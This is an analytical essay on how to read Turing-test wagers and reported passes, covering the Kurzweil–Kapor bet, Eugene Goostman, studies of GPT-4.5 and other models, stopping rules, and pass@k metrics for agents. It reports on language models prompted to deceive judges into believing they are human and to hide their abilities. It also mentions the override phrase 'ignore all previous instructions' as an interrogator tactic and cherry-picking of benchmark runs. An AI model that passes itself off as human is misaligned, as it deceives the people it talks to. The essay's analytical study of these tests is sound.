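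| Each judge is fooled (q) | Wins the vote in one trial | Wins the bet if any trial is enough | Wins if a session needs two of three | Wins if a session needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 22.6% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 88.8% | 31.8% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.8% | 87.5% | 33.0% |

At 30%, Kurzweil is the strong favourite on the literal reading, but Kapor is almost certain to win on the strictest one, even though the computer and the judges are the same. At 10%, Kapor is the favourite on any reading, but he still has more than a one-in-five chance of losing to a lucky pass if the computer needs to pass only one trial.

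#### What the calculation assumes

The table leaves out the rank test, so it overstates the chance of a lucky win in every column.

It also treats the three judges in a trial as independent. Judges who miss the same clues tend to be fooled together, which helps a computer that usually fails to fool a judge. If all three always reached the same verdict, a computer with q = 30% would win the vote in 30% of trials instead of 21.6%. Its chance of winning the bet would rise on all three readings, to 96%, 52% and 8%.

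The trials in a session may not be independent, because the same computer takes part in all of them and the rules don't clearly require new judges for each one. If all three trials always gave the same result, the chance of winning the bet would be 52% under each of the three readings. Real trials probably fall somewhere between that case and full independence, so the 89% is probably too high, and the 3% and 32% are probably too low.

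The computers may also improve. If q were 10% in the first session, 30% in the second and 50% in the last, the chance of at least one successful vote would be 94%.

The number of trials isn't fixed at nine. If nobody calls an early session, there are only three, and the chances at q = 30% fall to 52%, 12% and 1%. The number could also be higher, because three trials is only the minimum for a session and the foundation may hold more early sessions than it has to. With five trials in each of three sessions, the chance of at least one successful vote is 97%.

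### How much the safeguards help

#### Long interviews

The two-hour interview is probably the most useful safeguard because it lowers q itself. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises a popular online test, "Human or Not?", in which conversations lasted two minutes and each participant sent four or five messages on average. A judge in the wager has sixty times as long, which is enough to return to earlier answers and check whether the candidate is consistent.

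We don't know how low q would be. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that interrogators in three-player tests detected older language models more than 90% of the time, which would put q below 10%. In the stricter experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Recent models do much better, and *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two have convinced people they were human. But such results depend too much on the test's format for us to infer q for a two-hour interview.

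Long interviews help only if the judges use the time well. The committee chooses the judges "using its best judgment", and the rules don't require them to have any experience with AI. A judge who knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, but guesses which, will take the computer for a human three times in four. If all three judges guessed, the computer would win the vote 84% of the time, however poor its answers. Turing's game has only two hidden players, so an interrogator who guesses is fooled half the time. The additional human foils therefore make the vote easier for the computer to win.

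#### The rank test

The rank test makes up for some of this. Its effect depends on how judges rank a computer that has fooled them, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that a judge who recognises the computer ranks it last, while a judge who is fooled ranks one of the foils last and puts the computer in one of the other three places at random. With q = 30%, the computer's chance of passing both tests in a trial is 12.4%, compared with 21.6% for the vote alone. Its chance of winning the bet in nine trials falls to 70% if passing any one trial is enough, 12% if it must pass two of the three trials in a session, and 0.6% if it must pass all three.

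So the rank test helps considerably, but it can't make a rule that requires only one pass safe against a computer that fools three judges in ten. It also often fails capable computers. If a computer imitated humans perfectly, the judges could only rank the four candidates at random, and the computer would pass the rank test 56% of the time. It would then win the vote as well, if each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, because passing the rank test requires a median rank of at least 2, which means that no more than one judge ranked the computer last. On the strictest reading, even this perfect imitator would have only an 18% chance of passing a session.

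A real machine has further handicaps. All contestants may invent a life story, but the machine has no real one to rely on, and Kurzweil pointed out in 2002 that a fictional history is harder to defend. He concluded that an AI would need to surpass human intelligence to pass. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he adds that the machine would also have to hide its strengths, since solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. He calls the wager's rules much more difficult than other versions of the test. That is fair for a single trial, but the difficulty of the whole contest also depends on how many trials there are and how many the computer must pass.

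#### The cost of a session

Three trials take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils'. At $100 an hour each, their pay would total $12,600. Kurzweil has little financial reason to spend that repeatedly, because the $20,000 goes to charity even if he wins.

But an AI company that wanted to be the first to pass could easily afford the sum. A company can't call a session itself, but Kurzweil is allowed to raise the money from others, so the company could pay for a session and supply the computer. If the computer failed, Kurzweil would lose only money, though he might be embarrassed. The limit on the foundation's obligations therefore restricts the number of attempts more than the cost does.

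#### A committee that can repair the rules

The committee has three members. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name someone to serve in their place, and these two members choose a third who can represent a middle position. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee writes the detailed procedures for each session, including a way to resolve its own deadlocks.

Changing the general rules is harder. Kurzweil and Kapor must agree to a change, or the committee may make it if one of them is unavailable. Either way, a rule may be changed only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. The rules could count as unfair or inconsistent because the number is missing. The committee might also treat the number as a detail of procedure, which it could decide without the two men's agreement. Kurzweil or Kapor could object that the number is too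 important to be a detail because it may decide the bet.

Kurzweil and Kapor have a good chance of agreeing on a fair reading of the rules before the first session, because neither knows yet which reading will help him. If they wait and a computer passes one trial in three, Kurzweil could cite the literal wording, and Kapor could say that three trials must have been meant to provide more evidence. The third committee member might then decide the bet.

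### The bet in late 2026

The bet is still open. There is no public report that a session has taken place or that either man has conceded. Both men rejected a widely publicised claim in 2014 that a program had passed the test, Kurzweil partly because the conversations lasted only five minutes. When the foundation asked Kapor whether that result settled the bet, he answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed a pass by 2029 as "on track", which is a rating of the trend rather than the bet.

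Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil, though the available figures are about a year old. By October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and their combined forecast was an 85% chance that one would. A related question asked when an AI would first pass a long, adversarial Turing test with informed judges, and the median answer was May 2029. That is less than eight months before the wager's deadline, so a fairly small delay could change the winner.

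Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, were less confident. In July 2025, traders in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60%. That market counts a Kurzweil win only if the Long Now Foundation announces it. A November 2025 copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists another market, with the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 52%.

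These forecasts depend on both the ability of the machines and the chance that somebody organises the test and enters a suitable machine. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the rules demand, so Kurzweil should lose on a strict reading. Another thought that one of the two men might concede. The objection about training seems too strong, because the short tests that *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* discusses used existing models with carefully written instructions. But two hours of consistent deception is harder, and a company may not want its name attached to it.

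### Wording that would close the gap

The smallest useful change would keep the sessions as they are and add the missing number:

> A Session consists of three Trials. Each Trial has three Judges who have not judged an earlier Trial, and nobody may change the Computer during a Session. A Computer passes the Turing Test if it passes both the Human Determination Test and the Rank Order Test in at least two Trials of the same Session. There will be no more than three Sessions, including the final one in 2029.

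New judges make the trials closer to independent, and the fixed numbers prevent anyone from adding a trial after a near miss. The committee should also publish the result of every trial, including the failures.

Kurzweil and Kapor could do better by skipping the early sessions and holding all nine trials in 2029. The next table uses the same simple model of the rank test and assumes independent trials. The incapable computer fools each judge 30% of the time and passes 12.4% of trials, while the perfect imitator passes 56%.

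| Rule | Incapable computer wins | Perfect imitator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Three sessions of three, any trial is enough | 69.6% | 0.06% |
| Three sessions of three, two passes needed in one session | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Three sessions of three, three passes needed in one session | 0.6% | 55.5% |
| One session of nine, three passes needed | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| One session of nine, four passes needed | 1.8% | 14.7% |

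Requiring three passes out of nine is better on both counts than requiring two of three in any one session, because it counts passes from all the sessions together. Under the two-of-three rule, a computer that passes one trial in each of the three sessions loses despite having three passes. A perfect imitator averages only about five passes in nine trials, so three is not as low a requirement as it may look.

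Requiring four would suit people who think a false announcement that a machine has passed would do much more harm than a missed pass. With a single session, Kurzweil could no longer win early, and a computer that passes only in 2029 would get no benefit from practice under the real rules. He would lose little, because only three years are left and apparently no session has been held so far.

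## How to judge a reported pass

The committee for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager can watch every session, but most people learn of a pass afterwards, often from someone who hoped for it. Four questions help to decide how much such a report is worth:

1. How many attempts did the contender make?
2. How many contenders took part, in this contest and in earlier ones?
3. Which results did the organisers report, and how did they count them?
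4. What would a contender without the ability have scored?

The first three answers show how many chances there were to pass by luck, and the fourth shows how likely each chance was to succeed.

### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old boy, had become the first to pass the Turing test. According to the announcement, the program had convinced 33% of its judges that it was human, above the pass mark of 30%. The 30% figure comes from a forecast by Turing, which he never offered as a standard for passing.

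Warwick and Shah organised the event at the Royal Society in London and describe it in *Can machines think?* (2015). Thirty judges each ran five tests, one with each of five programs. In each test, the judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a person at the same time for five minutes, then marked each as human, machine or unsure. Goostman therefore made thirty attempts, and in ten of them the judge did not mark it as a machine.

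Thirty attempts are too few to show whether the program's true pass rate was above or below 30%. The 95% confidence interval, the range reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 17% to 53%. A program with a true rate of exactly 30% would get ten or more passes in 41% of such events, and one with a true rate of 20% would do so in 6%.

#### Five programs and several events

The other four programs scored 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, so the average of all five was 20%. If every program had a true rate of 20% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach ten out of thirty would be 1 − (1 − 0.061)^5, or 27%. An organiser who held two events of this size would have a 47% chance of seeing such a result.

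The same five programs had already competed at Bletchley Park in 2012, where Goostman convinced 29.17% of the judges, according to Shah's blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014). Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported that this was enough to win. Shah also gives Goostman 25% at an event in Reading in 2008. Discover Magazine's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* says that another program, Elbot, fooled the most judges that year, with three out of twelve. That is also 25%, so either the two programs tied or someone counted differently.

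These earlier results make it unlikely that Goostman was just an average program that got lucky. It came first in both 2012 and 2014, and its true rate was probably closer to 30% than to 20%. But a true rate near 30% also makes passing the 30% mark less impressive, because a program with a true rate of 30% that enters three events of thirty tests has an 80% chance of scoring above 30% at least once.

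Whether Goostman was the first program to do so depends on which events count. *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Shah, 2016) mentions a program that achieved a 50% deception rate at the 1991 Loebner competition, where the organisers restricted the topics. At an event in India in 2011, the program Cleverbot was rated 59.3% human in 1,334 votes. In London three years later, it came last of the five programs with 7%, so the format of a test can evidently matter much more than the program.

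#### Counting the same thirty tests in three ways

Warwick and Shah published the transcripts of the ten successful attempts along with the judges' verdicts. Six of the ten judges marked Goostman as human, and the other four were unsure. The program therefore convinced 20% of its judges that it was human, not 33% as the university had announced.

Warwick and Shah defend the higher figure because Turing wrote about the interrogator's chance of making "the right identification", and a judge who is unsure has not made one. They also consider a looser reading, under which a judge has to identify both the program and the person correctly. Three more judges failed to do that, which would raise the score to 43%. The same thirty tests can give 20%, 33% or 43%, and only the lowest figure is below the pass mark. Each way of counting is defensible, so organisers need to publish their choice before the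 contest.

Giunti objects to applying the 30% mark to this event. In Turing's game, where the interrogator must choose between the players, a perfect imitator passes half the time, and 30% is six tenths of that. The judges in London could also call both players human or both machines, or say they were unsure, so a perfect imitator could have scored far more than 50%. Giunti would compare the program's score with how often judges recognised the real people, but says Warwick and Shah don't report that figure.

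Their comments on individual verdicts let us compare Goostman's score with the human score across its thirty tests. The judges marked the hidden person as human in 23 tests, as a machine in five and as unsure in two. They recognised real people 77% of the time and took Goostman for human 20% of the time, about a quarter as often. If "unsure" counts as a success for both, the figures are 83% and 33%, and Goostman reaches four tenths of the human score. Both ratios are well below six tenths.

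#### What a much simpler program would have scored

The event included no program that everyone agreed was hopeless, so it provides no direct estimate of the luck rate. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber argues that Goostman was hardly better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned the user's statements into questions. He also reports an estimate by Luke Hunsberger, one of the judges, that five minutes of talking to two parties at once allowed only four or five exchanges with each.

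In a later test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. If a program had the same chance of fooling each judge in London, it would have a 13% chance of fooling at least ten out of thirty, and five such programs would have an even chance that at least one did. The comparison is rough because Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose between the two players. But it suggests that a program few people would call capable could have reached Goostman's score.

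### Ten games and a thousand games

Two newer tests of language models reached opposite conclusions. Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), which Giunti's paper criticises, describes ten runs with five teachers and five undergraduates as participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and with ChatGPT-4 on WhatsApp. After seven minutes, nine of the ten correctly identified the machine.

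If ten interrogators were only guessing, exactly nine would be right 0.98% of the time. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that there is less than a 1% chance of error in saying that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Giunti points out that this confuses the chance of the result if the machine is a perfect imitator, which is 0.98%, with the chance that the machine is a perfect imitator given the result.

Giunti adds that a significance test must also count the results that are at least as unlikely, which are ten, one or no correct answers. This raises the probability to 2.1%, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. At the 5% level, the result is compatible with a machine that fools anywhere from 1% to 44% of interrogators. Giunti is perhaps a little generous to the machine, because the machine fails only if interrogators are right too often. Counting only nine or ten correct answers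 gives 1.07%, which is still not quite significant at the 1% level.

Ten games can also make a poor machine look good. Many researchers say that a machine passes if interrogators do not do significantly better than guessing. In ten games, interrogators would have to be right at least nine times to reach significance at the 5% level, so a machine that fools only 30% of them would pass 85% of the time. In a hundred games, it would pass less than 1% of the time. Under this rule, anyone who wants a machine to pass has a reason to run a small test.

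#### GPT-4.5 as the human

Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people whom they recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as an interrogator and half as the hidden human. Interrogators had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program side by side, and then had to say which was the human. These are the combined results for both groups:

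| Program | Games | Interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 247 | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 123 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21.6% |

GPT-4.5 made enough attempts to rule out luck as an explanation for its score. The 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about 67% to 78%, and a program with a true pass rate of 50% would score this high in fewer than one in a trillion such series. No interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 more than once, so one gullible person could not account for several of its passes.

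Jones and Bergen considered more candidates than the six in the table. They first ran an exploratory study with five prompts (the written instructions that a model receives) and seven models, and kept what worked best. The best of up to 35 combinations could easily have been a lucky one. But they then registered their hypotheses and tested their choices in new games, where a combination that had only been lucky would probably have done worse. They also repeated the whole test on the second group of participants, and published the transcripts and the results for all six programs.

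The test included ELIZA and GPT-4o as baselines. ELIZA's 23% shows that the interrogators were not just guessing, since guessing would have given it about 50%. It also gives a rough idea of how often a system can pass by luck. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, so its score does not necessarily mean that they found its conversation convincing.

#### The role of the prompt

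The persona prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt without the persona still told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, but GPT-4.5's score with this prompt was half as high. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 without the persona won only 28% of games.

Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5's reliance on a prompt doesn't undermine its pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and engineers could train the same behaviour into a model. This seems right as long as we treat the contender as the model together with a prompt that people had written and selected. The test does not show that GPT-4.5 could have worked out for itself how to seem human. Prompts also matter when a model fails. Giunti criticises Restrepo Echavarría for using a single prompt in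 all ten runs, because a failure with one prompt shows little about what the model can do with a better one.

A score of 73% also means that interrogators picked the program as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can match that idea better than a real person does. The human players had no instructions to act like a slangy 19-year-old, and they might have done better with such instructions.

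#### Longer games and better questions

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the 2025 preprint of this research, covered only the five-minute games. Jones and Bergen have since added 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA. Tripling the time helped interrogators against ELIZA, but they still could not recognise the language models.

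All the interrogators were ordinary people with no training and no reward for being right. Only 12% of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though few did. The result is therefore strong evidence about short conversations with untrained judges, but much weaker evidence about the wager's two-hour interviews.

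### Seventy thousand verdicts

A very large number of attempts removes most of the luck, but it doesn't make an easy test harder. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a September 2025 manuscript by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered six tasks, including conversation, image captions and naming the main colour in a picture. In most of them, a judge saw a finished answer or conversation and had to say whether a human or a machine had produced it.

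In the conversation task, judges recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47%. When Blenderbot, an older chatbot, talked to another AI, judges took it for human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they recognised people talking to each other (64%).

Zhang and colleagues then let judges question a person and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in live conversations. The judges, who could choose the topic and ask personal questions, identified the model every time. The model sometimes replied that it was an AI. In a further 188 live tests with a Llama model without its usual safeguards, the judges made mistakes, but fewer as the conversations grew longer. So part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure came from its makers' safety rules rather than a lack of skill.

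In the colour task, a simple formula that averages the colours in a picture fooled the judges 34% of the time, which is a high luck rate. This formula would have passed by the standard of the 2014 announcement.

Even when human judges score close to chance, other judges may be able to tell machines from humans. Zhang and colleagues trained simple computer classifiers that recognised 83% of the machines' image captions, compared with 46% for human judges. People with expertise in AI were also better than other judges at spotting machines. A report that a machine is indistinguishable from a human should therefore specify who or what did the judging.

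### How much a pass should change our opinion

Bayes' theorem combines the answers to the four questions into one number. We start with the *prior*, the probability we gave the claim before seeing the evidence. We then convert it to odds and multiply by the *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false.

Suppose we think a machine has a 10% chance of being able, so the odds are 1 to 9. As in the earlier examples, an able machine passes 70% of its attempts and an unable one 30%, and the attempts are independent. If the machine makes a single attempt and passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds become 7 to 27, and the probability that the machine is able rises to 21%.

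| What we learn | Chance if able | Chance if unable | Probability that it is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed its only attempt | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| It passed at least one of ten | over 99.9% | 97.2% | 10.3% |
| It passed exactly one of ten | 0.014% | 12.1% | 0.013% |
| It passed exactly five of ten | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10% |
| It passed exactly seven of ten | 26.7% | 0.9% | 77% |

An announcement that a machine "has passed the test" does not show how many times it failed. Knowing only that it passed at least once in ten attempts provides almost no evidence of ability, because nearly every machine without the ability would do the same. But exactly one pass in ten is strong evidence against ability, because it means the machine failed nine times. Restrepo Echavarría's result was exactly one pass in ten, which on these assumptions would reduce a 10% chance of ability to about one in 7,900.

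For a full record of attempts, the likelihood ratio equals the stake in the betting test described earlier. Seven passes and three fails give a ratio of (7/3)^4, or 29.6.

The prior matters, but people who disagree about it can still use the same likelihood ratio. After seven passes in ten, someone who gave the machine a 1% chance of being able to do the task should raise that to 23%, and someone who gave it 50% should raise that to 97%.

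The assumed luck rate usually matters more. If a trick might let an unable machine pass 60% of its attempts, seven passes in ten raise the probability that the machine is able from 10% to only 12%. A baseline such as ELIZA is very useful because it helps estimate the luck rate, but it covers only one kind of unable contender, and a cleverer one might pass more often.

### Does the stopping rule matter once every result is known?

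The table takes no account of why the attempts ended after ten. Some statisticians think this is correct, and others think it is a serious mistake.

Suppose a contender passes seven of ten attempts and fails the last, and the organisers publish every result. They might have planned exactly ten attempts, or planned to continue until the third fail. A contender with a luck rate of 30% has a 1.06% chance of doing at least this well under the ten-attempt plan, but only a 0.43% chance under the three-fail plan. If the organisers allow a 1% chance of a lucky win, the same ten results are a loss under the ten-attempt plan and a win under the three-fail plan. The likelihood ratio is 29.6 under both plans.

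According to the *likelihood principle*, two sets of results are equally good evidence if they have the same likelihood ratios for every pair of hypotheses, even if the testing plans differed. Supporters of *error statistics*, the best known of whom is the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reply that we can't assess a result without knowing how often the procedure would have misled us.

#### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

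The statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle in 1962 from two premises that many of his opponents accepted:

- **Sufficiency.** Details that are equally probable under every hypothesis are not evidence. For example, if we know that a contender passed seven of ten independent attempts, the order of the passes tells us nothing more about its ability.
- **Conditionality.** If the organisers toss a coin to choose between a strict jury and a lax one, we should assess the result by the jury that sat, and ignore the one that might have sat.

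Mayo accepts suitable versions of both premises but denies that the likelihood principle follows. In her view, Birnbaum first assesses a result as part of the whole coin-toss experiment and then by the part that took place, so no single reading of the premises supports every step of his proof. Other philosophers have since offered revised proofs from somewhat different premises, and the dispute continues.

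Bayesians can reach the same conclusion without Birnbaum. They assume we should change our opinions by Bayes' theorem, and that the organisers' decision to stop depends only on the results so far. The chance of the whole record is then the chance of the results multiplied by the chance of stopping there, given those results. That chance of stopping is the same whether or not the contender is able, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

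Mayo rejects the assumption about Bayes' theorem because scientists often have no agreed prior, and she wants evidence that people can check without sharing one. A Bayesian can partly answer this objection by publishing only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own priors. The assumption about stopping can also fail. If a machine's makers stop because they know it is running out of prepared answers, their decision is evidence about the machine, so its probability doesn't cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

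#### The case for counting it

Mayo's argument also has two main premises. One is that results support a claim only if the test was *severe*, meaning that it would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. The other is that we can't know that probability without knowing what the organisers would have done after other results, including when they would have stopped.

Supporters of the likelihood principle usually object to the demand for severity. They ask why results that never occurred should affect what we conclude from those that did. If two organisers have identical records and differ only in whether they privately intended to continue after a bad start, it seems odd that one record should be better evidence than the other. Mayo answers that the intention matters because it changes the procedure. An organiser who would have continued after a bad start was more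 likely to end up with a good-looking record.

Her most persuasive example is an organiser who repeats an ordinary significance test until it gives the desired result, which it eventually will. If stopping rules are irrelevant, we apparently have to treat this result as if it came from a test of fixed length.

Bayesians reply that a likelihood ratio is much harder to manipulate than a significance test. By Ville's inequality, an unable contender has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, no matter when the organisers stop. This guarantee holds only if the organisers choose the able contender's 70% pass rate in advance, or assign fixed weights to a range of possible rates beforehand. If they pick whichever rate fits the results best, the ratio is certain to reach 20 eventually, and the error statistician's complaint is justified.

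An organiser writing the rules of a contest cannot ignore the stopping rule, because it determines how often contenders that lack the tested ability will win. For a reader who has the complete results and two clearly stated hypotheses, the likelihood principle seems more convincing, since attempts that nobody made are not evidence about the machine being tested. But few reports provide both. In Goostman's case, the organisers never said what pass rate they expected from a machine that could really converse.

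### Selective reporting and the inverse gambler's fallacy

Both sides of this dispute agree that hidden results matter. The likelihood principle applies to the evidence we have, and if a company announces its passes but not its failures, our evidence is only that it passed at least once. We may also not know how many attempts it made. If the company is equally likely to have made one attempt or ten, and would have announced any pass, its announcement raises the 10% prior only to 13%.

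Readers can also make too much of other attempts. In a 1987 article in *Mind*, the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees somebody roll a double six and concludes that the dice have probably been rolling for a long time. Hacking called this the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. The chance of a double six on that roll is 1 in 36 however many rolls came before it, so seeing it is no evidence of earlier rolls.

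The gambler's conclusion would be reasonable if he had been waiting outside and his friends had promised to call him in at the first double six, because a long evening of rolls is much more likely to produce that call than a single roll. He sees the same dice in both cases, but when he waits outside, he sees them only because they landed on double six.

How a session was chosen affects what we can infer from a reported pass. Suppose we know that a machine lacks the tested ability but passes 30% of its sessions, and that its makers are equally likely to have run one session or ten. If we choose a session at random and see the machine pass, it is still equally likely that they ran one or ten. If we hear from them only because the machine passed, there is a 76% chance that they ran ten. Now suppose we don't know whether the machine has the ability, and start with a 10% probability that it does.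 A pass in a session we chose ourselves raises that probability to 21%, even if there were nine other sessions that we know nothing about. A pass that the makers chose to show us out of ten sessions raises it only to 10.3%.

This also affects the calculation for Goostman. The 27% chance that at least one of five programs would reach ten out of thirty is the right figure for someone who would have heard about whichever program did best. For someone who had picked out Goostman before the event, perhaps because it had won in 2012, the right figure is the 6% chance for a single program, because the other four entrants gave Goostman no extra attempts.

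## Testing AI agents: one success or success every time?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by editing files or changing a customer's booking. Researchers can give an agent the same task again and again and let a program mark each attempt, or run. They can therefore count every failure, but they still have to choose how to summarise the results. Two measures are common, and they match the once-is-enough rule and the every-time rule:

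- **pass@k** is the chance that the agent succeeds in at least one of k runs.
- **pass^k** is the chance that it succeeds in all k runs.

If an agent succeeds in 70% of independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34%. The agent can therefore look nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on which figure its makers publish.

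*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) attributes these two figures to "empirical testing" and treats the 63-point gap as evidence that tests overestimate agents. Its only source for the figures is a company's online guide, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), which calculates both from the formulas for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The guide cites Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post that describes a hypothetical airline agent rebooking flights with the same success rate. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody tested an agent to get these figures.

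### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody knows a real agent's true success rate, so researchers estimate both measures from c successes in m runs. They consider every possible way of picking k of the m runs. The share of these picks that contain only successes is the estimate of pass^k, and the share that contain at least one success is the estimate of pass@k:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

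estimated pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

As before, C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. For a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks, researchers estimate each task separately and then average the estimates.

If the runs are independent, these estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off when k is close to m. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and only one contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They interpret this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

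With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 100% (after ten successes), 20% (after nine), 2.2% (after eight) or zero. An agent with a true success rate of 80% per run gets an estimate of 100% about 11% of the time and an estimate of zero 32% of the time.

Some researchers use (c/m)^k instead, which gives 17% for eight successes in ten. This estimate varies less but is too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, it averages 29% over many sets of ten runs, while the true pass^8 is 17%. Ten runs are too few for either formula to give a precise estimate. Eight successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, and so with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

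Agarwal and colleagues also ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of several tasks, with simulated customers of different personalities. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the agent succeeded in 88–94% of runs, depending on the customer's personality, but its estimated pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. This large gap comes from a single run, since one failure in 16 gives 50% and two failures give 23%.

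### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software, with automated tests that check whether the agent has fixed each one. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two sets of tools and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

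The gap between a combination's best and worst scores over ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with one set of tools scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, averaging 23.9%. Most researchers run a benchmark only once. A developer who ran it ten times and published the best score would have gained 2.5 points over the average in this example without improving the agent.

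Even at the least random setting, the scores varied because computers don't always round and group their calculations in the same way. In one pair of runs, the model began with identical text but continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run solved the task.

Small reported improvements may therefore be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that researchers need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

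They also compared single runs with sets of five:

| Agent | Single run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task in a single run, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs and only 0.5% all five times. The real gap is much smaller because the tasks, like the company designs discussed earlier, are a mixture. The agent nearly always solves some and almost never solves others. A benchmark's average score alone is therefore not enough to calculate its pass@k or pass^k.

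The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 is 24.9 points, which the paper's introduction wrongly gives as the largest gap between the best and worst case. For DeepSWE-preview alone, the gap between the worst case (pass^5) and the best case (pass@5) is 37.4 points.

### Twenty runs of business tasks

Thinkingbox, a benchmark that first appeared in August 2026, tests agents on office work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe its 507 tasks, which come from retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to change records, for example to refund part of an order. A program then compares the records with the correct ones, and any missing or extra change counts as a failure. Li and colleagues tested 18 models and ran each one 20 times on every task. These are some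 of the results:

| Model | Single run | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are almost equal on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra's results are much more consistent across repeated runs. It completed 231 tasks every time and never completed 147, so three quarters of the tasks always had the same result. Kimi-K3 completed 68 tasks every time and never completed 31, which together make up only a fifth of the tasks.

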